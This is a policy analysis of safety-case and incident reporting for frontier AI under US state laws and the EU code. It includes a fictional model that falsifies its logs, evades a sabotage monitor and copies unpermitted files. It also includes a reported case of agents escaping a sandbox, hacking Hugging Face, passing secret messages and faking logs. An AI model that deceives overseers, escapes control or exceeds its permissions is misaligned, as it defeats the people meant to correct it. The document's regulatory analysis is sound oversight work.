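| Means | Scores on tests of general ability, programming and AI research; share of the company's own programming tasks the model can do; hacking and persuasion skills; ability to recognize a test or hide its reasoning | How much the model helps with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, compared with public models; whether staff can talk it out of refusing |
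| Motive | Behavior when the model appears to be unobserved; cheating to earn a higher score in training; signs of deception in its internal workings; odd behavior in daily use | Background checks; breaches of security rules, malicious or not; how the company deals with worrying conduct; number of people flagged |
| Opportunity | Tasks and permissions; how much of its code goes into use without human review; the monitor's catch rate and false alarms; results of attempts to defeat the safeguards | Number of people at each level of access, including to versions without safety filters; logging; approvals that need several people; defenses against coercion; penetration tests |

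Evidence that a model lacks the means goes out of date fastest, because models keep improving. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Delaney and colleagues therefore want figures from the company's daily work as well as test scores, such as the share of computing that goes to experiments designed by models, and how much the company spends on models for research compared with researchers' salaries. An agency could use these figures to see AI research speeding up inside a company before any new product appears.

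Motive is harder to measure. The main method is the honeypot, a staged situation in which the model seems free to act against the company's interests. A model that recognizes the staging may behave well only during the test. The standard sets a deliberately low bar for reporting odd behavior in daily use. If another company's model has misbehaved badly, the developer should also explain why its own is unlikely to do the same, because most training methods share the likely causes.

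Evidence about opportunity is most convincing when people regularly try to break the safeguards. Engineers can instruct a model to defeat the monitoring, or train one to misbehave and see whether the monitoring catches it. Delaney and colleagues expect evidence about motive to matter most in the long run, because a capable enough model could get around any safeguard.

A developer has to argue only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that from AI systems already available to the public. It does not have to account for dangers that would exist anyway, but the acceptable level of risk can rise with every dangerous model that any company releases. The state definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that is easy to find elsewhere, but otherwise do not compare a model's risk with that of existing systems. A summary that reported only the added risk could therefore leave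 out something the statute covers.

The standard also has rules on candor. A report should give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and put bounds on its uncertainty where possible. If any listed evidence is missing, the report should explain why, so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. A technical annex gives the prompts and scoring rules so that others can repeat the tests.

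Three questions determine when a report is due. The developer first asks whether the system is riskier than anything it has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a new way that makes hidden goals harder to rule out. If so, the developer asks whether anything has invalidated the last safety case, such as an increase in means, motive or opportunity, or a serious unforeseen incident. If something has, it sends an update within 14 days, covering the whole case or only the parts that changed. If nothing has, it asks whether three months have passed since the last report. If they have, a new report is due, which can largely repeat the last one if little has changed. Even with the 14-day deadline, the model may have been working on the company's systems for two weeks before the update arrives.

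The company sends the insider half to agencies in a separate confidential annex, because describing who can reach the weights and how it monitors those people would help a thief. The annex may also contain admissions that a company would not want to publicize, although Anthropic publicly acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that its security was not sufficient to defend against sophisticated insiders.

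### Facts about internal models

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of questions rather than an argument, grouped into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A developer would disclose, for example, what share of its inference compute goes to internal models, how long those models work without human steering (from seconds to days), and which uses it forbids.

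For companies that find the full list too heavy, they give four questions priority:

- Which worrying behaviors does the developer monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

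The two proposals differ most in which models they cover. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if customers can use the same model. Delaney and colleagues define internal use to include released models with "expanded access", but their scope test covers only systems riskier than the company's public ones and does not list access. If a company released a model and kept using it on its training computers, it would still have to answer Charnock and colleagues' questions about the model, but its duty to report under Delaney and colleagues' standard would be unclear.

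The proposals also differ on which changes require a new report. Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days or at any significant change, whichever comes first. They approve of the 14-day proposal's trigger but would also require a report when a model is put to a new privileged use, even if the developer thinks its last safety case already covers that use. For example, a company would have to report moving a model from writing code to grading its successor's safety tests. They concede that such changes may be frequent and that companies could be tempted to rush their reports.

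Charnock and colleagues say much less about insiders in this proposal, mainly asking how many employees have access and how senior they are. They pay more attention to the public, and prefer a regular standalone report to a section in a system card because much internal work isn't connected to a product release. They are also warier of comparisons, since a company might use a competitor's weak governance to justify its own.

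Neither group reports testing its list on a real filing. An agency with few staff could compare companies fastest with the four priority questions, but it would need something like the six cells to judge whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence. A developer could answer the four questions on the first page of its core assessment and organize the rest by cell.

### From evidence to signature

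There is little research on turning risk assessments into filings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) surveys risk planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, but leaves out recording and reporting to keep the work manageable.

The example of a fictional developer, Pellworm, illustrates the missing steps. On February 8, 2027, Pellworm starts using a new model, P5, to write and run code on its training computers. Pellworm's monitor is the one that caught 46 of 50 planted sabotage attempts.

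The staff first set the scope by listing every model that does privileged work. They find P5, a version of P5 without safety filters that 12 testers use, and an older public model that still generates training data. P5 carries the most risk, so most of the assessment covers it, with a note on how far the conclusions apply to the other two. The staff then list specific things that could go wrong. P5 could weaken the safety tests for its successor, or a tester could use the unfiltered version to plan a cyberattack.

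In the evaluations, P5 faced 300 staged situations where it could have copied files it had no permission to touch, and it did so twice. In 60 of the 300, its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, so its good behavior in those runs is weaker evidence. The monitor was tested on only 50 attempts, so its true catch rate on sabotage of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 81 to 97 percent. Pellworm has promised to stop unsupervised runs if the rate falls below 90 percent, but the test is too small to show whether the rate is below that threshold.

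All four attempts that the monitor missed were small changes to test data, spread over several days. Pellworm responds by removing P5's access to test data. Under residual risk, it writes that slow sabotage of other files could still go unnoticed and explains why it accepts this risk for now.

A reviewer from outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument. She finds that the people who built the monitor also wrote the 50 attempts, so they may have written the kind of attempts it catches. Pellworm adds her objection to the assessment and commissions a second set of attempts from another team, due in May. If Pellworm had left the objection out until the new results arrived, the assessment would have given the agencies more confidence than its own staff had.

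The head of monitoring signs for the test results, the head of security signs for the insider annex, and the chief executive signs for the decision to accept the remaining risk. Lawyers check the wording against each statute, but they don't sign for facts they can't verify.

In September 2026, the Department of Financial Services, which houses DIGIT, gave financial firms guidance on cybersecurity risk assessments. Lowenstein Crypto's *Crypto Brief* reports that the department's examiners had found incomplete inventories, inconsistent methods and assessments with little connection to the controls in use. The department advised firms to link each risk to a control or to a decision to accept it. The guidance does not cover AI developers, but Pellworm should expect similar questions from DIGIT.

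### One assessment, four documents

Pellworm's core assessment is 90 pages long. California and New York require only a summary, so Pellworm writes a ten-page summary that both states can use. For simplicity, this example assumes that Pellworm has no users in Illinois.

The EU's claim to information about internal use is less certain. Delaney and colleagues note that the AI Act does not state explicitly whether such use is in scope. However, Pellworm has signed the Code of Practice, so its Model Report must describe all security measures and how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. P5 goes on sale on June 14, so the AI Office receives the report almost four months after the state agencies could have read about the model.

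| Document | Shared text | Added text | Left out or redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| California summary | Scope, threats, main results, safeguards and remaining risk | The schedule that Pellworm has chosen | Technical annex; insider evidence goes in a separate confidential annex |
| New York summary | The same words as in California | Calendar quarter covered; any schedule agreed with DIGIT | As California |
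| EU Model Report | The same results, with the full argument behind them | Risks to health, rights and society that the state definitions exclude; expected uses; reasons for accepting the remaining risk; all security measures | Insider evidence goes in a separate confidential annex |
| Public transparency report | A short account of the risks, results and outside evaluators' part | Release date, languages and intended uses | Insider evidence; details that would help someone evade the monitor |

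A developer cannot redact the public report merely to avoid embarrassment. In New York, it may redact only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must justify what it removes, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Publishing the two honeypot failures would be awkward for Pellworm but would not reveal a trade secret. Pellworm could more easily justify withholding the wording of the prompts that produced them, since it could teach a later model to recognize the test.

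### A filing calendar for 2027

A developer can use New York's filing dates in both states. The Department of Financial Services' guidance gives developers 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter to file the internal-use summary, according to the National Law Review. California accepts any reasonable schedule, so Pellworm tells Cal OES that it will follow New York's. If the thirtieth day falls on a weekend, Pellworm files on the Friday before.

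| Date | Filing | Recipient | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Registration complete | DIGIT | State deadline |
| January 29 | Summary for October to December 2026 | Cal OES; DIGIT if it wants one | Pellworm's California schedule |
| February 22 | Full report on P5 | Cal OES and DIGIT | Harmonized standard: 14 days after internal use began (voluntary) |
| April 30 | Summary for January to March | Cal OES and DIGIT | 30 days after quarter end |
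| May 21 | Notice that the monitor's catch rate is below 90 percent | Cal OES and DIGIT | Pellworm's own promise |
| June 4 | Update on the monitor and what has changed | Cal OES and DIGIT | Harmonized standard: 14 days (voluntary) |
| June 14 | Transparency report; Model Report | Public; AI Office | Release of P5 |
| July 30 | Summary for April to June | Cal OES and DIGIT | 30 days after quarter end |
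| October 1 | Revised framework, with reasons | Public | 30 days after a material change on September 1 |
| October 29 | Summary for July to September | Cal OES and DIGIT | 30 days after quarter end |
| By December 31 | Yearly review of the framework | Public, if Pellworm makes a material change | State laws |
| January 28, 2028 | Summary for October to December 2027 | Cal OES and DIGIT | 30 days after quarter end |

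It is unclear whether DIGIT expects a summary in January, because the quarter it would cover ended the day before New York's law took effect, so Pellworm should ask. Pellworm must also send the AI Office an updated Model Report if later findings require one. Incident reports have their own, much shorter deadlines.

If Pellworm did only what the law requires, it would drop the February and June updates. New York and California would then first read about P5 on April 30, after it had been in use for 81 days.

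### How versions drift apart

The May entry in the calendar comes from the second set of sabotage attempts, written by people who had not built the monitor. The monitor caught 41 of 50. The April summaries contain the figure 46, and the June Model Report contains 41. Both are correct, but an official who saw both without the test dates might conclude that Pellworm had misled someone. Officials may well see both, because New York's office may pass internal-use summaries to other governmental entities at its discretion, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains.

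Different legal thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose Pellworm also has a smaller model, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. This is above the European threshold and below the American one, so "all our covered models" includes it in a European report but not in a Californian one. "Acceptable" also changes meaning, because the European conclusion covers harm to fundamental rights and the state summaries do not.

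Redaction can make a true statement misleading. The core assessment states that the monitor caught 46 of 50 attempts and missed every one that involved slow changes to test data. If Pellworm removed the part about test data on cybersecurity grounds, readers would see the high score but not the monitor's main weakness. A safer redaction would keep the score and note that the misses shared a feature the company has withheld.

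Ordinary editing can also make a filing less precise. A lawyer in one office changes "46 of 50" to "the great majority", and the next quarter's author copies the vaguer version. Since all three state laws prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a careless edit to one filing can expose the developer to liability, and the other filings make the misleading statement easy to prove.

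Pellworm can prevent most of this with a claims register, which lists every factual statement in its filings with the exact wording, the evidence, the date and the documents that contain it. One entry reads, "In tests completed on February 19, the monitor caught 46 of 50 planted sabotage attempts." When the May results arrive, staff can see from the register that the statement appears in the February report and both April summaries, so they know which agencies need the new figure.

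Each claim has one owner, who alone can change its wording. The National Law Review similarly recommends that companies assign an owner to each commitment in a framework and keep evidence of how assessments influenced decisions. The head of monitoring owns the monitoring claim. A lawyer who wants to soften its wording has to ask her, and she can refuse if the new wording doesn't match the test.

Pellworm keeps a log of why the versions differ. The entry for the smaller model would record that the Model Report covers one more system because the European threshold is lower, and who approved the difference. Pellworm also keeps an unredacted copy of everything it publishes. New York requires companies to retain unredacted information for five years, which gives an investigator time to compare what the company knew with what it published.

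These controls make filings consistent but don't ensure accuracy. If the February tests were too easy, every agency would receive the same overconfident figure. Separate teams writing their own reports might have disagreed and exposed the problem. A company that uses a single core assessment therefore relies more on internal reviewers to challenge it, as Pellworm's reviewer did by asking who had written the tests.

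### What a template gains and loses

Delaney and colleagues want regulators, or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, to turn their standard into a common template. If DIGIT received the same six cells from every large developer, it could quickly compare how much of their models' code the companies review and notice when a company stopped reporting a figure.

Some of the numbers would be less comparable than they looked. A 92 percent catch rate against crude sabotage may be worse than 82 percent against subtle sabotage, and readers could see the difference only in the technical annex. Test scores also stop distinguishing companies once the best models score near the maximum. Charnock and colleagues warn that this may already be happening with two of the benchmarks they recommend.

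The larger danger is boilerplate. A company that has to answer the same questions every three months will be tempted to paste in last quarter's answers, and the harmonized standard makes this easier to justify by allowing a routine report to repeat most of the previous one. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers could treat any list as the most they need to disclose. New York's experience with financial firms shows that the problem persists beyond a regime's early years. Firms there were already producing risk assessments, but examiners found that some had little connection to the firms' actual controls.

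A template could standardize how developers report numbers while letting them explain their reasoning in their own words. It would have boxes for catch rates, access counts and the share of code that people review, each with the date of measurement. The developer would then explain what had changed and which piece of evidence most weakened its conclusion. Pellworm could still write in October that nothing material had changed, but the date beside the monitor's catch rate would show whether anyone had tested the monitor since May.

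## Deciding whether an incident must be reported, and by when

An incident report is due a set time after the developer learns something, whereas a quarterly summary is due on a date known in advance. For an incident, the developer therefore has to work out what it has learned, whether this meets a legal definition, and when the reporting period began.

Pellworm, the fictional developer, has sold its model P5 since June 2027 and now has users in Illinois as well. At 9 a.m. on Monday, August 2, Pellworm's monitor flags a gap in the logs of P5's work on the training computers. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, an engineer establishes that P5 deleted entries showing that it had opened files without permission, and wrote false ones in their place. Nobody was testing P5 for such behavior. At 11 a.m. on Friday, the company's incident committee concludes that the event is a critical safety incident.

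### Detection and facts

The state laws leave detection largely to the developer. A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but no statute sets a minimum level of monitoring. A company with poor logs will therefore discover fewer incidents and have to report fewer.

The European code is stricter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must also watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents to them.

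After the monitor raises an alarm, Pellworm's staff need to answer the questions that the definitions depend on. Did the model deceive the company, and was anyone running a test meant to make it do so? Did the weights leave the company's computers? Has anyone died or been injured? Staff should also write down when they learned each answer, because those times may determine whether a report was late.

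### Testing the facts against each definition

*California SB 53* (2025) and the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly define a critical safety incident in the same four parts. Two require a death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which can be property damage alone. The fourth, on deception, requires no harm.

The European code sets a separate reporting deadline for each type of harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for violations of fundamental rights. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also sets deadlines of ten days for a death and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights.

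| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | Yes, if the breach is serious; no injury needed |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if this causes death or bodily injury | Only if it leads to a serious breach or another listed harm |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Yes, without injury, if it happens outside a test meant to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if it leads to a listed harm |
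| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| A model contributes to a single death | Only through stolen or altered weights, or loss of control | Yes |
| A model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure | Only if the event also fits one of the state categories | Yes |

The state definition has a surprising gap for misuse that kills a small number of people. If a customer used P5 to make a chemical weapon and killed three people, the incident would involve no theft of the weights and no loss of control by Pellworm. It could qualify only as harm from a catastrophic risk that had come about, and three deaths are far below the threshold for that risk. A prosecutor could argue that three deaths are enough if the weapon could have killed 50, but the more natural reading is that the harm itself must reach the threshold.

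P5's false log entries were clearly deceptive and were made during ordinary work, but Pellworm still has to decide whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The statutes contain no test for that. One could argue that it does, because a model that falsifies logs could hide something worse, or that it doesn't, because the files were harmless and the monitor detected the deception within a day.

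### When each clock starts

| Regime | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Deadline for P5's false log entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Friday, August 6, 3 p.m. |
| New York | The same, or a determination that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Friday, August 6, 3 p.m., or Monday, August 9, 11 a.m. |
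| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | August 18 or August 21 |
| EU code | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | None, unless a listed harm follows |

"Reasonable belief" depends on the facts a company has, not on what it has concluded from them. Pellworm had the main facts on Tuesday afternoon, so its Illinois report is due four hours after the committee meets on Friday. Moving the meeting to the following week wouldn't change that deadline. Pellworm could argue that until Friday it had facts about deception but none about catastrophic risk. That possible dispute is another reason to record what staff knew and when.

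The company makes the determination, so it can influence when the clock starts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) joins the two triggers with "or" and does not specify that the earlier one governs. Pellworm would be unwise to rely on the later one. A company nearly always has the facts before it makes a determination, so if it could wait for the determination, the words about reasonable belief would have almost no effect.

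California's statute does not define "discovering". Pellworm's report is due on August 18 if it discovered the incident when the engineer found the false entries, or on August 21 if a company discovers an incident only when it recognizes the event as an incident. None of the three laws specifies whose knowledge counts, so a junior engineer's finding might start the reporting period before any manager has heard of it.

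### The first report and what follows

Pellworm can meet the state requirements in a few sentences, though it should add that it does not yet know whether P5 has done this before.

Two weeks later, staff find eleven earlier cases. All three states allow Pellworm to amend its report, but none requires it to. The first report was accurate when Pellworm filed it, and the ban on misleading statements does not clearly require a company to correct a report that has since become incomplete. An agency could therefore have only one incident on file when the company knows of twelve.

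The European code requires much more, including the chain of events, the model's role, the people affected, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories can supply this information in stages. According to the Future of Life Institute, the code calls for updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

### Stolen weights

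At 2 a.m. on Monday, September 13, 2027, a large transfer from a server that holds P5's weights sets off an alarm at Pellworm. By 4 p.m. staff have confirmed that someone used a contractor's password to copy all the weights. Nobody has been harmed.

Pellworm does not have to file an incident report with any of the three states, because the theft has not resulted in death or bodily injury. It must report the theft to the AI Office by Saturday, September 18. If it files on Friday the 17th, its first update is due by October 15. If it resolves the incident on October 29, its final report is due by December 28. California's emergency office and DIGIT might learn of the theft from the quarterly summary on October 29, but that summary covers risk from internal use, so Pellworm could decide to leave the theft out.

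On Thursday, September 16, at 9 a.m., Pellworm learns that the thief is using P5 to plan an attack on a water-treatment plant near Rotterdam. There is now an imminent risk to life, but read literally, the statutes do not require Pellworm to call anyone. The states' 24-hour rule covers a "critical safety incident" that poses such a risk, and the theft still isn't one because nobody has died or been injured. A court might read the statutes more broadly, and any sensible company would use its own judgment and call the police within minutes.

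On Saturday, the attack shuts down the plant, and a chlorine leak injures a worker. Pellworm learns at 2 p.m. that the attacker used P5 and is threatening a second plant. The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, so it becomes a critical safety incident in all three states, even though the injury occurred in the Netherlands.

| Recipient | Theft confirmed: Monday, September 13, 4 p.m. | Threat to life: Thursday, September 16, 9 a.m. | Worker injured, second attack threatened: Saturday, September 18, 2 p.m. |
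|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | No report | No report | Sunday, October 3 |
| DIGIT (New York) | No report | No report | Tuesday, September 21, 2 p.m. |
| Illinois emergency management agency and Attorney General | No report | No report | Tuesday, September 21, 2 p.m. |
| AI Office | Saturday, September 18 | Saturday, September 18 | Monday, September 20, for the disruption at the plant |
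| Police or another suitable authority | No duty | No duty on a literal reading; otherwise Friday, September 17, 9 a.m. | Sunday, September 19, 2 p.m. |

Pellworm never has to report directly to the attorneys general of California or New York.

In the Pellworm incidents, the three states were entitled to a report when P5 falsified its logs, but only the AI Office was entitled to one when a thief took the weights. A developer that tested each event against one definition and assumed the others would match could miss a filing in either case.

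### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, and moved from machine to machine until they reached the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face in search of the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

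New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. In California, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about three parts of the definition, because although OpenAI had lost control of its models, nobody died or was injured, and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion.

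The deception part is harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, contrary to KQED's explanation. The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and a breach of another company by some 700 agents is fair evidence that it does.

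METR's findings, the best evidence for the opposite view, came out in late August, after the hearing and Snow's public answer. His office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it does not show whether this incident was reportable. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation.

The case for a European filing was stronger. OpenAI has signed the code, which covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when no one is injured. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the code's incident duties apply throughout a model's life, including before it is on the market, so an internal test is not automatically exempt. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives July 20 as the day it found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so a five-day deadline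 counted from then would have fallen on July 25. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not have included the AI Office.

Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover that incident either. Under the code, whether the incident had to be reported would depend on how serious the breach was, and a company and a regulator can easily disagree about what counts as "serious".

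### An incident that came to light late

OpenAI says it learned in August that an Australian Medicare portal had been accessed on June 18, and that it reported the incident on September 10. If those dates are right, at least 44 days passed before the company knew. No reporting deadline would have been running during that time, because each one starts only when the developer knows of an incident or has the facts to believe one occurred.

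The second delay, from learning of the incident to reporting it, was between 10 and 40 days. If the incident had been reportable in California, OpenAI would have met the 15-day limit only if it had discovered the incident on or after August 26. It would have missed a 72-hour limit, or the code's five-day limit, if it had discovered the incident on any date in August.

Access to a government portal does not by itself injure anyone, so in California only the deception part of the definition could have required a report. In Europe, OpenAI would have had to judge whether the breach was serious and whether the code covers breaches of systems outside the EU. None of the four regimes specifically requires a developer to notify a government when the developer's model has entered that government's system.

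### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On August 21, about a month after learning of its models' escape, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a proposal to extend the law to frontier models during training and evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

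This would close the gap that the Hugging Face case exposed, and the word "could" might also cover failed attempts. But the definition protects only third parties. It would still exclude the theft of P5's weights, because the victim was the developer, and any incident in which a model broke through its own company's security but went no further. The FRONTIER Act's definition is wider because it includes loss of control without injury.

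California's legislative session was almost over, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models in training if the changes did not pass.

### Early reports and near misses

An early report lets an agency warn others while the warning is still useful. In the Rotterdam case, Pellworm knew on Monday that its weights had been stolen and on Thursday what the thief planned, but its report to California was not due until October 3, fifteen days after the injury. That timetable is odd for an emergency office, and the proposed 48-hour limit would largely correct it.

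A report filed within three days will also be incomplete and partly wrong, and writing it takes time from the people containing the incident. After 72 hours, Pellworm might know that P5 had falsified its logs but not why. An agency can still act on that, for example by asking whether other developers have seen the same thing, as long as the remaining details arrive later. The European approach of a short first report followed by compulsory updates is better than either a fast deadline or a slow one alone. New York and Illinois set a fast deadline but don't require updates, though DIGIT could probably add that requirement by rule.

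Lawmakers in California and New York considered broader definitions that would have covered some near misses. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. New York's original text, as Mondaq describes it, covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including unauthorized access to its weights. The New York legislature later replaced that definition with California's.

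The main reason to count near misses is that catastrophes are rare. An agency that hears only about deaths may receive no reports for years, and then one that comes too late to help. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, about two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require that any official be told about this activity in May, though nobody can know whether an official who read about it then would have foreseen the attack.

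Counting near misses as incidents could also give an agency more reports than it can review. New York's original list included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and AI agents take small steps that nobody requested all the time. A cautious company would report thousands of these, while a less cautious one might stop looking for them, because the reporting deadline starts to run only when the company learns of an incident.

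Both problems are smaller if the law lists events that a company can observe, instead of requiring the company to judge what an event suggests. The list could include weights leaving the company's control, and a model entering an outside system without permission or falsifying its own logs. Lesser events, such as an escape attempt that the sandbox stopped, could wait for the quarterly summary. If New York had such a rule with its present deadline, Pellworm would have had to tell DIGIT about the stolen weights by 4 p.m. on Thursday, September 16, two days before the chlorine leak.

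## How filings pass between agencies and stay confidential

Suppose Pellworm, the fictional developer, decides that P5's false log entries are reportable. It files with DIGIT on August 6, 2027, and with California's Office of Emergency Services on August 18. Both offices then have a description of how a model got around its developer's monitoring. Other agencies could use it to look for the same behavior at other companies, but anyone who stole it would learn what Pellworm's monitor misses. State law determines who else may read the filings.

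### Storage, access and review

California's need-to-know rule is stricter than New York's access rule, and the California statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also requires "all necessary precautions" to enforce the rule. New York requires only reasonable precautions and personnel "authorized to know", so DIGIT could comply by putting its whole team on an access list.

Both rules cover reports "related to internal use of frontier models". Legislators probably had the quarterly summaries in mind, but the phrase also covers Pellworm's incident report, because P5 was working on the company's own computers. It would not cover a report about a customer who misused P5, however sensitive the contents. Neither statute specifies how long the office must keep a report or whether it must record who opens it.

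New York's DIGIT office may also want outside help. If it wanted the Binghamton research centre to read confidential summaries as well as published frameworks, it would have to decide whether university researchers can count as authorized personnel.

New York and California each require an office to review developers' incident reports, but not their quarterly summaries. Each office may also review incident reports from members of the public. Neither law defines "review", sets a deadline for it or requires the office to reply to the developer.

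The result will therefore depend on the staff. In September 2026 WRFA, a radio station in Jamestown, New York, reported that DIGIT had hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. Department of Financial Services employees with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due to join. In California, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's system for years. One of the report's contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

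### Who may pass reports to whom

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who may forward | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | DIGIT |
| Which documents | Incident reports; reports from employees | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries |
| To whom | Legislature, Governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" |
| What the office weighs | Must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security | May consider the same risks; also the incident's severity, continuing danger and the need to coordinate |
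| Exempt from the public-records law | Incident reports, internal-use assessments, employees' reports | Incident reports, internal-use assessments, any report that DIGIT forwards |
| Annual summary | From January 1, 2027, to the Legislature and Governor | From January 1, 2028, to the Governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two committees |

California's list of documents leaves out the internal-use summaries. The statute does not expressly forbid the emergency office from forwarding them, but a power to share two named kinds of document would normally be read to exclude a third, and the need-to-know rule supports the same reading. The office could therefore send Pellworm's incident report to the state's Attorney General, but probably not the April summary that described the monitor's weakness. The Attorney General would have to get that summary from Pellworm.

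New York's power to share filings is much wider. The New York State Senate's text does not limit the recipients to New York agencies, so DIGIT could send Pellworm's incident report or its summaries to the FBI, California or the AI Office in Brussels.

Neither state requires its office to tell a developer that it has forwarded a report, or to impose conditions on the recipient. Pellworm might not learn that a third agency had read its report until that agency called.

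### Public-records exemptions and annual summaries

Either office can refuse a journalist's request for Pellworm's incident report. Whether New York's quarterly summaries are exempt is less clear because of a drafting error. The exemption covers assessments of internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to file the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably follow the legislature's obvious intention, and New York's general exemptions for trade secrets and public safety would protect many summaries anyway. The legislature could avoid a lawsuit over the error by correcting the section number.

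The exemptions protect a report from public-records requests, but they do not by themselves stop a court from ordering its release in a lawsuit or prevent the state from using it against the company that filed it. Each exemption also applies only to that state's own public-records law. If California's emergency office sends a report to a federal department, the federal Freedom of Information Act governs the department's copy.

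The anonymized annual summaries are the only part of this information that either act allows to be released more widely, and they must not compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If P5's false logs were the only incident in 2027, that year's summary would cover a single case.

New York's report can include more than California's. DIGIT may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could publish, for example, the range of monitor catch rates reported by all developers. California's clause mentions only critical safety incidents, so the state's first summary may leave out the Hugging Face intrusion, which the emergency office did not count as one.

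### Sharing New York's reports with other states

DIGIT may send a report to another state, but it needs a secure way to do so. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel between states. Narayan starts with unreleased models, such as the research model behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A state with no frontier AI law cannot require a developer to tell it about such a model.

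The RAISE Act's forwarding clause already provides the legal power to forward filings. DIGIT is also part of a financial regulator, and state financial regulators are used to sharing confidential information. Their national association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, runs a State Examination System in which examiners from different states can work on the same company and exchange confidential papers. If DIGIT could use a similar system, New York would not have to build a channel for sharing filings or ask its legislature for one.

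New York's exemption binds only New York's agencies. If a bank regulator in Texas received Pellworm's summary, Texas law would determine whether a newspaper could obtain it. The laws that keep bank examinations secret may not cover a document about an AI developer. DIGIT could first ask the regulator for a written promise of confidentiality, but that promise would not override a Texas law requiring the summary's release.

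Even California's exemption has a gap. It covers incident reports submitted to the emergency office under California's statute and internal-use assessments made under that statute. A copy of a New York filing received from DIGIT would not exactly fit either description, so California would have to rely on its general exemptions to keep the copy confidential.

A financial regulator is also an odd recipient for a report about a model that falsifies its logs. It would need permission to pass the report to an emergency or police agency that could act on it, and doing so would create another copy. Sharing between states would mostly run in one direction, from New York to the others. California's power to send reports to "appropriate state agencies" probably covers only agencies in California, and it does not cover summaries. New York could begin sharing without a new statute, as Narayan argues,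 but other states might need new statutes to protect what they received or to send anything back.

### What cybersecurity shows about many recipients

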